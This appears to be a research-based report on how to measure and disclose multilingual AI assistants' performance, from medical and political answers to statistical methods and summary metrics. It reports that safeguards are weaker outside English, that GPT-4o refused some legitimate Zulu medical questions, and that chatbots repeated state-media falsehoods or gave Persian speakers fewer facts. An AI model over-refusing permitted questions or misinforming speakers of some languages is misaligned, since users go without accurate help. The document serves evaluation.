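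That result is reassuring only if the model's marks are reliable. The researchers compared them with medical experts' marks on 45 replies each in Thai, Chinese and Japanese. The model's mark was within one point of the experts' for 95.6% of the Thai replies but only 64.4% of the Japanese ones, where it was usually too harsh. They did not compare marks in Zulu or Swahili, where the model's marks matter most.

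Giving a model medical reference material does not reliably help. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026), which covers six languages including Basque and Kazakh, reports that the effect of such material varied with the language and the size of the model.

### When the right answer depends on the country

*HealMed*, like most multilingual medical tests, uses the same correct answers in every language. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) question this practice in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. How a drug works in the body does not depend on the patient's language, but medical guidelines differ between countries. US guidelines for deciding who needs osteoporosis treatment combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use a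 tool with about fifty more variables.

A test can therefore penalise good advice. Bui and colleagues describe a study of a chatbot that gave Indian women information about sexual and reproductive health. HealthBench, a widely used medical test, marked down the chatbot's dietary advice because the fish it mentioned did not match a list of fish sold in the US. Some older evidence has the same problem. "Better to Ask in English", a 2024 study, compared answers in other languages with translated English reference answers, so it counted some differences as errors without checking whether they suited the reader's country.

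In other cases, the answers conflict, so at least one must be wrong. Bui and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 judged depression to be less severe when the same case was presented in Chinese rather than English. The comparison cannot show which judgement was correct without a clinician's independent assessment of the cases.

Professionals disagree about how far answers should adapt to culture. Bui and colleagues surveyed 170 medical professionals, 121 language-technology researchers and 57 anthropologists in Germany, Spain and the US. The anthropologists favoured adapting answers, while the other two groups were divided. Nobody has yet shown which approach leads patients to better decisions.

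Testers can avoid much of this dispute by naming the country in the question. If a question about cancer screening says that the patient lives in Ohio, the recommendation should be the same in Spanish and English, though the wording and tone can differ. Testers can then mark both answers against US guidelines.

### Slant and falsehood in political answers

A question that names a country still leaves an assistant to decide how favourably to describe its government. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, they rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons (50% would mean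 no difference). Their ratings showed no meaningful difference for questions about other subjects. A single score for Chinese, averaged across subjects, would obscure this effect.

The likely cause, state-coordinated media in the training data, is also concentrated in particular subjects. In a large public collection of training text, Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents overlapped with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. When they trained the small model Llama 2 further on 6,400 state-coordinated documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.

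GPT-3.5 is out of date, but the researchers have since repeated the work with current models. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, describes how they asked GPT-5.5 questions about 38 countries. The less free a country's media, the more often the answer in its own language was kinder to those in power than the English answer.

These results measure slant. A favourable answer can be factually correct, and the English answer is not necessarily neutral. Lin and Blachez (2026) come closer to measuring accuracy in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, a study for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims. When asked typical users' questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, although ChatGPT, Gemini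 and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

Five of the claims were about Taiwan and five were about Western countries. The chatbots repeated the Taiwan claims 38% of the time in Mandarin and 33% in English, and the claims about Western countries 25% of the time in Mandarin and 15% in English. (The two Mandarin figures average 31.5%, slightly below the overall figure that NewsGuard reports.) Someone asking about Taiwan in English was therefore more likely to get a false answer than someone asking about the West in Mandarin. With only five claims per subject, a different selection could change the pattern.

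Lin and Blachez also found stock phrases from Chinese officials and state media in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones, a much wider relative gap than for false claims. A provider that reported only one measure would mislead readers about the other.

*How AI Chatbots Fail Persian Speakers on Antisemitism* (Anti-Defamation League, 2026) found both kinds of difference in the same set of Persian and English answers. In March 2026 the League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions, ten times each in each language. It reports 800 answers, although this design would produce 640. Its analysts read machine translations of the Persian answers, and a native speaker checked a sample of 20.

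The League separates gaps in interpretation from gaps in knowledge. In English, Gemini called the word "Jewlike" an antisemitic trope. In Persian, where the equivalent word is a common insult, it mostly discussed geopolitics. People may disagree about how an assistant should handle a word that is normal in one language and a slur in another, and the League acknowledges that it applied a Western framework. The gaps in knowledge are harder to defend. When asked whether Americans were dying in the war with Iran, Gemini mentioned American casualties in English, but in Persian it described what might happen if a war began. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links and its Persian answers none. The League gives no error rates, so its study doesn't show how common these failures are.

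### Longer documents

People also give assistants long documents to read, such as contracts, medical records and official letters. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handled long texts in 26 languages. In the simplest task, the model had to find a sentence containing a number that was hidden in a book. The accuracy gap between the five languages with the largest Wikipedias and the five with the smallest was 11 points at 8,000 tokens and 34 points at 128,000. A provider that tested only the shorter texts would have missed about two-thirds of the gap at 128,000 tokens.

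The models, which included Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, are now old, so these figures are out of date. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5, on United Nations reports of up to 128,000 tokens. But the reports exist only in the UN's six official languages, so the results cannot show whether newer models still struggle with long texts in Swahili or Tamil.

The amount of digital text in a language does not fully predict these results. On the longer texts, models averaged 88% in Polish, 83.9% in English and 62.1% in Chinese, the fourth-lowest score of the 26 languages. Many of the errors were incorrect answers that the number was not in the text, which could be a serious mistake for someone checking a contract for a penalty clause.

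Comparing languages at the same number of tokens can also understate the problem for users. Kim and colleagues did this in their main results, so texts in languages that need more tokens were shorter. A Tamil speaker with a 100-page contract would reach the lengths at which models fail sooner than an English speaker with the same contract. Token counts also vary by model, and one Tamil document in the study came to 42,124 tokens for Gemini and 103,990 for Qwen. When the instructions and the document were in different languages, accuracy varied by up to 20% depending on the language of the instructions. Tests therefore need to include combinations such as a question in Yoruba about a letter in English.

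### Safeguards tested in few languages

Developers train and test safeguards mostly in English and a few other widely used languages. Safeguards include refusing dangerous requests, rejecting hateful claims and responding well to someone in crisis. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works in Yoruba. All four models in the Anti-Defamation League's study were less likely to reject antisemitic claims in Persian than in English. The models in ISD's test refuted false election claims almost as often in Spanish as in English, but Spanish is one of the languages developers are most likely to have covered.

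Safeguards can also block legitimate questions more often in some languages than in others. In *HealMed*, the older model GPT-4o refused none of the 400 open-ended medical questions in English and eight in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused none in either language. A provider that describes its safeguards should therefore name the languages it tested. For each one, it should report how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests and how often it refused reasonable ones.

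### Which combinations to test

Testing every language in every subject would take over a million questions, so providers need a rule for choosing which combinations to test. A reasonable rule is to test a language separately in a subject when a wrong or incomplete answer could cause serious harm before the user is likely to notice the mistake. Drug doses, voting deadlines, immigration appeals and replies to people in crisis would qualify. For other subjects, the general score for the language is usually enough.

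Which languages to test depends on the subject. Where the rules are local, the provider should include the languages that people in that place use. For voting in Ohio, that means Spanish as well as English. Where the facts are the same everywhere, as with the maximum dose of a common painkiller, the provider should include languages with very different amounts of digital text. The contrast between Thai and Zulu in *HealMed* is a reason to test several languages with little digital text.

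If that still leaves too many combinations, the provider can rank them by

priority = harm from a wrong answer × plausible gap

If nobody has tested a combination of language and subject, the plausible gap should be the largest one measured on that subject in a comparable language. Using zero instead would push untested languages to the bottom of the list and keep them there.

The formula deliberately leaves out the number of users. On the MedQA questions, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 5.3 points in German and 20 in Zulu. If 100,000 people each asked one such question in German and 10,000 did so in Zulu, the gaps would produce about 5,300 extra wrong answers in German and 2,000 in Zulu. Ranking by that total would put German first, even though each Zulu speaker's added risk of a wrong answer was almost four times as high. The provider could still set a minimum number of speakers to keep the list manageable,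 but it should say so.

Six subjects in 20 languages, with 400 questions each, would take 48,000 questions, less than 5% of the full grid. The questions should resemble what people ask for in each subject. Medical tests need to include written advice as well as multiple choice, and legal tests need some long documents. Some combinations also need regular retesting because rules change. Minnesota changed its rules in 2024 to let any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot, but in June 2026 models still gave voters the old requirement that the witness be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary.

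## Estimating scores for small and untested groups

Even a plan that tests only the most important combinations requires 400 good questions for each one. A provider may have only 50 medical questions in Burmese and none in Oromo. It can still publish useful estimates for both if it shows how uncertain each one is.

### How many questions a score needs

A test contains only some of the questions that people might ask, and a different selection would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large that difference typically is. If a model gets a share p of n unrelated questions right, then

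standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A model that gets 80 out of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4 points, so the interval is 80% plus or minus about 8 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula is unreliable for scores near 100%. If a model gets 30 out of 30 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score about 4% of the time. A standard alternative, Wilson's interval, gives a range of 89% to 100%.

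Comparing two groups takes many more questions. With a separate set of questions for each group, the number needed to detect a gap of d is

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power). Distinguishing a score of 90% from one of 87% takes roughly 1,770 questions per group.

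Asking the same questions in both languages reduces that number, because questions with the same result in both cancel out. If the model gets 6% of the questions right only in English and 3% right only in Burmese, about 780 questions are enough.

Testers who cannot find more questions can ask each one several times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example that compares two models on 198 questions. The smallest gap the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also reports that this kind of analysis can detect differences several times smaller.

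However, collecting more answers to similar questions reduces uncertainty less than adding new questions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* has 100 maths problems in each language, each in 20 versions with different names and numbers. A model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points, but treating the 2,000 answers as unrelated would give at most 1.1. Differences between the 100 problems account for 93% of the uncertainty, so adding versions would barely reduce it. Halving the standard error would take about 400 problems.

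Published margins often treat related questions as independent. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, for example, are the same 250 problems in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this for one of Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding from this year that standard errors from typical testing software are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a published margin of 4 points should be between 7 and 10. *evalci* (2026) points out that many scores have no margin at all.

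### False alarms among many groups

Suppose a provider compares 42 languages with English and calls a gap significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If the model is equally good in every language, the provider should still expect about two significant gaps (42 × 0.05 = 2.1). If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 88%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting the difference between 90% and 87% then takes about 3,760 questions per group instead of 1,770. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the provider reports as significant.

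Both corrections make it harder to detect real gaps, especially in small groups. A provider that reports only significant gaps could therefore hide poor performance in a language by testing it on few questions or by adding more comparisons. It is safer to publish every score with its interval, say how many comparisons were made, and retest the lowest-scoring groups on new questions.

The retest is necessary because the lowest of many scores is usually below the model's true accuracy for that group. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in all 42 languages and each test has 100 questions, the lowest score will typically be about 71%.

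### Pulling small groups towards the average

Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each group's score towards the average of all groups, and it moves the scores based on the fewest questions furthest. In its simplest form,

estimate = w × group's score + (1 − w) × average of all groups

w = spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies. Say a group scores 70% on 50 questions, and groups average 85% with a spread of 8 points. The group's standard error is about 6.5 points, so w is 64 ÷ (64 + 42), or 0.60. The estimate is 0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 85, or about 76%. If the 70% came from 500 questions, the estimate would be 71%.

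Across many groups, these estimates are usually closer to the truth than the raw scores. But they can hide a real weakness, because the method also moves a weak group's score towards the average. If the model's real accuracy in a language is 60%, a test of 50 questions would produce an estimate of about 71% on average, so readers would expect 29 wrong answers in 100 instead of 40. The languages with the fewest test questions are often the ones that models handle worst, so the method may raise scores most where the model is weakest.

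The estimate also depends on which groups the provider averages. If the 70% score is for a low-resource language, and such languages average 65% with the same spread, the estimate is 68% instead of 76%. A provider that averages Yoruba with French, German and Spanish will report a higher estimate for Yoruba than one that averages it with Hausa and Igbo.

Anyone who publishes a shrunken estimate should therefore print the raw score and the number of questions beside it. Readers also need the interval, which runs from about 66% to 86% in the first example, and the list of groups included in the average.

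### Borrowing from other customers' tests

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, extend shrinkage to the case where several customers buy the same model and each tests it on its own data. One hospital may have only 40 test questions from Somali speakers, but other hospitals and the provider may have some too. SureMap combines their results as follows:

1. Each customer calculates the average score and the number of examples for each group. It can share these summaries without sharing the underlying data.
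2. The method treats a group's true score as a sum of effects. For women over 64, it adds a default value for the group, a shift that applies to all of that customer's groups, an effect for women, an effect for people over 64 and an effect for the combination.
3. It works out how large each kind of effect tends to be by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate. This formula estimates the method's own error from the observed averages, so nobody has to set data aside for checking.
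4. It combines each group's own average with the score that the sum predicts. The group's own average counts for more when it has more examples. The default values come from all the customers' results together.

For an assistant, the attributes could be language and subject. An estimate for medical questions in Burmese would then draw on Burmese results in other subjects and medical results in other languages. This would help less where the gap between languages varies a lot by subject, because each combination would have a large effect of its own that is hard to estimate from other results.

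Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap by treating each group's average over a large dataset as the truth and checking how close the method came using small samples. In one test, 50 US states and territories stood in for customers, and the model predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. With a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the error of the plain group averages, and it improved the results for 48 of the 50. Plain averages would need about four times as much data to achieve the same gain. In a speech recognition test with 20 simulated customers, SureMap cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for every customer.

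The method beat all the single-customer methods even when only two customers took part. It also improved estimates for a customer working alone with patient records or Llama 3-70B's income predictions, mostly for small groups. On speech recordings, it did about as well as an older shrinkage method.

None of these tests compared answers in different languages. Khodak and colleagues also warn that their estimates are biased towards less disparity, which could make a model look fairer than it is, so they consider it extremely important to also examine the intervals. A smaller average error across all groups does not guarantee a better estimate for the group most unlike the others.

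### How much of the language gap follows a pattern

Borrowing across languages works only if the scores follow a pattern. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, looked for one in the results of seven open-weight models on 15 tests covering 63 languages. Nine of the tests are mainly about knowledge, and six are about reasoning. The basic statistical model is

score = overall average + test effect + language effect + model effect + noise

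The language effect is how far scores in a language are above or below what one would expect from the test and the model. These effects had a standard deviation of 7.8 points on the knowledge tests and 8.8 on the reasoning tests.

The researchers then added data on each language's script, family, amount of digital material, and distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. The standard deviation of the unexplained variation between languages fell to 3.5 points on the knowledge tests and 2.1 on the reasoning tests. They estimate that these facts explain 79% of the variance between languages on the knowledge tests (90% interval 57–93%) and 92% on the reasoning tests (73–99%). They conclude that most of the variation between languages can be predicted before testing.

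A fuller version of the statistical model also includes effects for combinations, such as an AI model that does unusually badly in one language. The table shows how this version divides the variation in scores.

| Source of variation | Knowledge tests | Reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Model and test in combination | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Differences in how much splitting words into more tokens affects each model | 1.4% | 12.1% |
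| Model and language in combination | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Test and language in combination | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Language, beyond the known facts | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

Language accounts for a small share of the variation in the table because the table excludes variation that the known facts already explain. On reasoning, the largest source of variation is the combination of model and test, so a model's result on one reasoning test poorly predicts its result on another. Uppadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each reasoning test separately.

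The 79% and 92% probably overstate how well one could predict a new language's score. They describe how well the facts fit languages already in the data. The paper's glossary lists about 18 scripts and 19 language families for the 63 languages on the knowledge tests, so some of these categories must contain very few languages. If only one language uses a script, the script's effect can account for that language's whole score without helping to predict any other language's. Uppadhyay and colleagues excluded their text-generation tests from the main analysis for this reason.

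They also tested actual prediction by hiding one language at a time from a test and estimating its scores with a different statistical method. The average error was 4.0 points on knowledge and 6.9 on reasoning. But the method could still use that language's results on other tests, which would not exist for a completely untested language. For the languages with the least digital material, the errors were 7.0 and 10.6 points, each based on only five cases.

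Facts about a language also do little to predict how a particular model departs from the pattern. For combinations of model and language, Uppadhyay and colleagues found departures of around 5 points that none of their measurements explained. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, facts about languages explained 92% of the variation in average difficulty, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models did in individual languages. A disclosure describes one model, so it depends on the variation that is harder to predict.

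### Predicting a score with no test

Researchers tried to predict missing scores before today's assistants existed. *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (2021) used the amount of training text in a language and the language's grammatical features. Later work added how finely the model's tokeniser splits the language's words and how closely the language is related to others. The amount of training text seems to be the most useful language feature. It had the largest effect of any language feature in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, in line with what Arčon and colleagues found.

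A provider can also estimate scores from its model's internal representations. In *DEPART*, the best predictor of a model's score in a language was how closely its internal representation of sentences in that language resembled that of the same sentences in English. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on knowledge and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. Measuring the similarity requires translated sentences but no answer key. Deployers of closed models cannot measure it because they have no access to the models' internals.

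*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* gives the clearest test of predicting scores for a language with no results. The researchers left out each of 15 languages in turn, fitted their statistical model to the other 14, and predicted the missing scores. Predictions for a given language model were off by 6.0 points on average, compared with nearly 10 when using that model's average score in the other languages.

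They then added a few problems in the missing language:

| Problems added | Average error for a given model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 points |
| 1 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 2.7 |

Using only one or two problems made the predictions worse, because such a small sample can be badly unrepresentative. The errors are measured against the score on the full set of 100 problems, which is itself uncertain.

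Some predictions were far off. The open model Apertus-70B was predicted to score 75% in English, based on its size and the language's features, but it scored 23%. Several large models did much worse in Estonian than predicted. None of the 15 languages originated in sub-Saharan Africa, so the 6-point error is weak evidence of how accurate predictions would be for Yoruba.

Translation quality is another possible stand-in, since translated sentences exist in about 200 languages. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compares how well 14 open-weight models translate with how they score on nine tests. For the model Phi-4, translation quality had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on the reading test Belebele across 115 languages, although Belebele uses passages from the same collection as the translations. The median correlation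 was 0.72 for school maths and 0.62 for INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge. A correlation of 0.62 leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained. Issaka and colleagues recommend translation as a first screen, followed by proper tests where needed.

Predicting scores from published papers is less accurate. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that searches papers for related results and estimates the missing score. Its average error was about 10 points, ranging from 5 on summarisation to 20 on maths. The error was 11.7 points when the papers covered only distantly related languages. It was still 9.4 points when they covered the right language and model family, perhaps because papers test different versions of a model under different conditions. The system correctly chose the best model or language for a task 21.6% of the time.

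All these methods are weakest for languages unlike any that testers have covered. *Multi Task Learning For Zero Shot Performance Prediction of Multilingual Models* (2022) warns that predictions become less accurate when a new language's features differ greatly from those of the languages in the data. Sometimes data on a language's features is missing. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026), which predicts how much training in one language helps with another, left out 14 of 38 languages because a grammar database had too little information on them.

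### When to publish an estimate

A prediction with an average error of 6 points is less precise than it sounds. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 7.5 points, and 95% of them fall within plus or minus 15 points. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a score from 20 ordinary questions has the same standard error. A native speaker who checks a few dozen questions can therefore give the provider better evidence than the prediction, so a lack of data is a weak reason to rely on an estimate for long.

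Until then, an estimate is worth publishing if the method has already predicted scores for similar languages and similar tasks with an error small enough to be useful. The provider should judge this by the errors for languages with a similar amount of text, because the average over all languages will usually make the method look more accurate than it is. With the 10.6-point error that Uppadhyay and colleagues found for the least-resourced languages on reasoning, a prediction of 50% would have a range of about 24% to 76%. Because that range runs from unusable to fairly good, the provider should enter "never tested" instead. An estimate based on school maths should not appear as a score for medical advice in any language.

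Estimates are safer as warnings than as reassurance. A mistakenly low estimate leads some people to check answers they could have trusted, but a mistakenly high one could lead a hospital to skip its own trial. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (2026), which presents a tool that labels the parts of words for linguists, similarly suggests that software could show the tool's output only in languages where the predicted error rate is below a set limit. For drug doses or legal deadlines, a provider could add a warning when the estimated score is low but remove it only after a real test.

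A published estimate needs the coverage status "estimated" and should never appear in the same column as measured scores without it. The provider should publish each estimate with its likely range, the method, the languages and tests used, and the method's error on similar languages. A shrunken score also needs the label, because part of it comes from other groups. If the provider later tests a language whose score it had estimated, it should publish both figures so readers can judge how far to trust the remaining estimates.

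## Turning many group scores into a few figures

Few readers will study a table of scores for 42 languages, so whoever publishes one usually adds one or two summary figures. The choice of figure can make the same assistant look excellent or badly unequal.

### One assistant, seven summaries

Take an invented assistant whose users write in five languages.

| Language | Accuracy | Share of traffic |
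|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 70% |
| B | 93% | 15% |
| C | 90% | 10% |
| D | 84% | 4% |
| E | 63% | 1% |

In the formulas below, s₁ to sₙ are the accuracies in the n languages, and w₁ to wₙ are the languages' shares of traffic.

| Summary | Formula | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-weighted average | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ | 93.4% | "More than 93% of answers are correct" |
| Macro-average | (s₁ + … + sₙ) ÷ n | 85.0% | "Accuracy averages 85% across languages" |
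| Worst-group score | lowest s | 63% | "In one language, over a third of answers are wrong" |
| Gap to English (language E) | English s − E's s | 32 points | "Accuracy drops by up to 32 points outside English" |
| Ratio to English (language E) | E's s ÷ English s | 0.66 | "Even the weakest language keeps two-thirds of English accuracy" |
| Ratio of error rates | (100 − lowest s) ÷ (100 − highest s) | 7.4 | "Some users get seven times as many wrong answers" |
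| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation of s ÷ macro-average | 0.14 | "Scores typically differ from the average by only 14%" |

The usage-weighted average describes the assistant's output as a whole. Out of 10,000 requests, the assistant gets 656 wrong, and only 37 of those are in language E. Even answering every request in E correctly would raise the average by less than 0.4 points.

The macro-average gives E the same weight as English, but it depends heavily on which languages the provider lists. Adding ten languages that each score 94% would raise it from 85% to 91% without improving any answers. Leaving out E would raise it to 90.5%, raise the worst-group score to 84% and reduce the ratio of error rates to 3.2.

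Testers can also average over combinations of groups. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a test in which the question and the evidence can be in different languages, specifies one macro-average for languages and another for pairs of languages. The second gives every pair equal weight, so that results on common pairs don't hide results on rare ones, such as a Yoruba question about an English document.

The two ratios differ so much because an accuracy of 63% is about two-thirds of 95%, while an error rate of 37% is 7.4 times 5%. Near the top of the scale, the ratio of accuracies hides large differences in error rates. Scores of 99% and 96% have a ratio of 0.97, although errors are four times as common in the second language. The ratio of error rates is closer to what users notice, but it becomes unstable as the best score approaches 100%. If English accuracy rose from 95% to 98%, the ratio would jump from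 7.4 to 18.5, even though nobody writing in E would be worse off. The gap in accuracy shrinks when English gets worse. Cutting English accuracy to 90% would narrow the gap from 32 points to 27 without helping anyone.

The coefficient of variation does not measure how good the scores are. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out that a model that is equally weak in every language shows "perfect parity". On their knowledge tests, Sarvam-30B had an average score of 35.4% and a coefficient of 0.153, while Qwen3.5-4B had 52.5% and 0.197. Sarvam looks more even, but most users would be better off with Qwen.

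The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, has the same weakness. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022) applies it to languages, with 0 meaning equal scores and values near 1 meaning extreme inequality. The coefficient can also make large differences look small. The lowest Gini coefficient that Uppadhyay and colleagues found on the knowledge tests was 0.064, for a large Qwen model. That model's scores in its best and worst languages differed, on average, by 36% of its mean score.

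### Measuring a model against the others

A low score in Wolof, a West African language, may come from a weak model, a hard test or a language that no model handles well. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, try to separate these causes. They use the same kind of basic statistical model as *DEPART*, and add up the overall average, the language effect and the task effect to get the score that an average model would achieve in a given language on a given task. They call this the performance potential, and treat it as an estimate of what is achievable with current technology. Then

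performance realisation ratio = actual score ÷ performance potential

A ratio of 1.1 means the model scored 10% above the norm. The measure of how evenly a model performs is the standard deviation of its ratios, across every language and task with a score, divided by their mean.

Hu and colleagues applied the method to 1,364 published scores, covering 13 model variants and 11 datasets. All the scores come from MEGA, a 2023 benchmark study that included GPT-4, so the models tested are now old.

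The method corrects for differences in which tests cover which languages. Haitian Creole appears in only one of the datasets, which is easy for models. The language therefore ranks tenth out of 53 by plain average score, but 34th by estimated potential. Repeating the analysis on two other collections of tests gave a similar ranking of languages.

GPT-4 had an average ratio of 1.07 and a spread of 0.23. XGLM, a much weaker model, had an average of 0.73 but a spread of only 0.10. When testers translated the questions into English first, GPT-4's average rose to 1.11 and its spread fell to 0.10. A deployer that adds a translation step may therefore get more even performance from the same model.

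The main objection is that existing models set the norm, which is the estimated potential for each language. On a typical task, that potential is 77.7 for English and 22.9 for Wolof. A model that scores 22.9 in Wolof therefore gets a ratio of 1.0, the same as a model that scores 77.7 in English, and its provider could truthfully report that the model achieves its full potential in Wolof. If every developer neglects a language, the norm for that language stays low and none of them looks bad.

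Hu and colleagues chose this kind of norm because they consider equal scores hard to achieve while languages have such unequal amounts of data. They define a fair model as one that scores as well in each language as is realistic today. This is a reasonable way to judge a developer's work, but a Wolof speaker needs to know how often the answers are right. The ratio is more useful to a hospital choosing a model. If its current model has a ratio of 0.7 in Burmese, another model would probably do better, but if the ratio is 1.0, switching may not help much.

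Dividing by the potential also distorts the spread. A model that scores ten points above the norm in every language would have a ratio of 1.13 in English and 1.44 in Wolof, so its uniform advantage would appear uneven. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that a smaller spread means fairer service for users.

Uppadhyay and colleagues add that the statistical model behind the ratio has no term for an AI model that is unusually weak in one language. Hu and colleagues kept the statistical model simple partly because only averages across languages are available for many multilingual benchmarks. Publishing a summary without the underlying scores makes this kind of analysis harder for others.

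### How much each language should count

An average can also fall between the macro-average and one weighted by population. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, cover the whole range with one formula:

weight of language i = nᵢ^τ ÷ (n₁^τ + n₂^τ + …)

where nᵢ is the number of speakers. If τ is 0, every language counts equally. If τ is 1, each language counts in proportion to its speakers. With traffic shares in place of speakers and τ at 0.5, language E in the example gets a weight of 5.4% instead of 1%, and the average is 90.8%.

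The choice of τ affects which languages a developer would improve first. In 2021, a τ near 1 gave priority to widely spoken languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already served fairly well. Intermediate values gave priority to widely spoken languages that were badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Values near 0 gave priority to the languages of very small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri.

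Blasi and colleagues average over about 6,500 languages, so languages without a test result lower the average. This removes the incentive to leave out difficult languages. But it assumes the technology is useless in any untested language, which may be wrong.

Providers can most easily weight group scores by their own traffic, but traffic is a poor guide to who needs the product. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with language models. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations and an estimated 25.9% of internet users, while Chinese accounted for 1.8% and 19.4%. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared in one conversation.

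The internet estimate appears to date from 2020, and the chats came from early adopters. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in languages other than English, so the public logs would be a bad source of weights for a current assistant. In the five-language example, if English has a weight of 76.3% and the other languages share the rest in their original proportions, the average is 93.8%. Reducing the weight of English to 25.9% lowers the average to 91.1%, which means about two-fifths more wrong answers.

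Even accurate traffic records have a circular problem, because people use a tool less where it works badly. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, compared AI use in 147 countries and economies. In 2025, 9.9% of people used AI where the main language had little digital text, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Most of that difference reflects other factors. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, they estimate that use in the first group was 2.1 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, or about 20% relative to actual use (95% interval: 4% to 38%). They infer that poor performance is the cause, but they did not measure performance.

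Other people keep using the tool but switch to English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* found that English was over-represented in conversations from places whose main languages 2024 models handled badly. Those requests are recorded as English, so traffic data don't show these users' demand for service in their own language.

The formal model by Hashimoto and colleagues shows how strong the effect could be:

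users next month = users this month × share who stay + new users

Suppose that each month 100 new people join in each language and the share of users who leave equals the error rate. The number of users then settles at 100 ÷ error rate. English, with 5% errors, would have 2,000 users, and language E, with 37%, would have about 270. The plain average of the two scores is 79%, but weighting by users gives 91%. Language E has fewer users only because of its higher error rate, yet having fewer users reduces the effect of those errors on the weighted average. Real users are probably less sensitive to errors, so the actual effect would be smaller.

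If everyone who writes in E stopped using the assistant, the usage-weighted average for all five languages would rise from 93.4% to 93.7%. A provider can fairly use usage weights to report what share of last month's answers were right. To show how well the assistant would serve people who might use it, the provider needs weights that don't depend on the assistant's quality, such as numbers of speakers or equal weights.

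### What each summary values

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, ask how to choose between two models when neither is better in every language. They found that researchers usually picked the one with the higher plain average and gave no ethical reason. Comparing the models' scores in their worst languages instead can change which one is chosen. In published results for labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, XLM-R averaged 72.6% and MMTE 72.3%, but XLM-R scored 15.9% in its worst language and MMTE scored 43.1% in its own. On one question-answering dataset, MMTE's average was 7 points lower than XLM-R's, but its worst score was 18 points higher.

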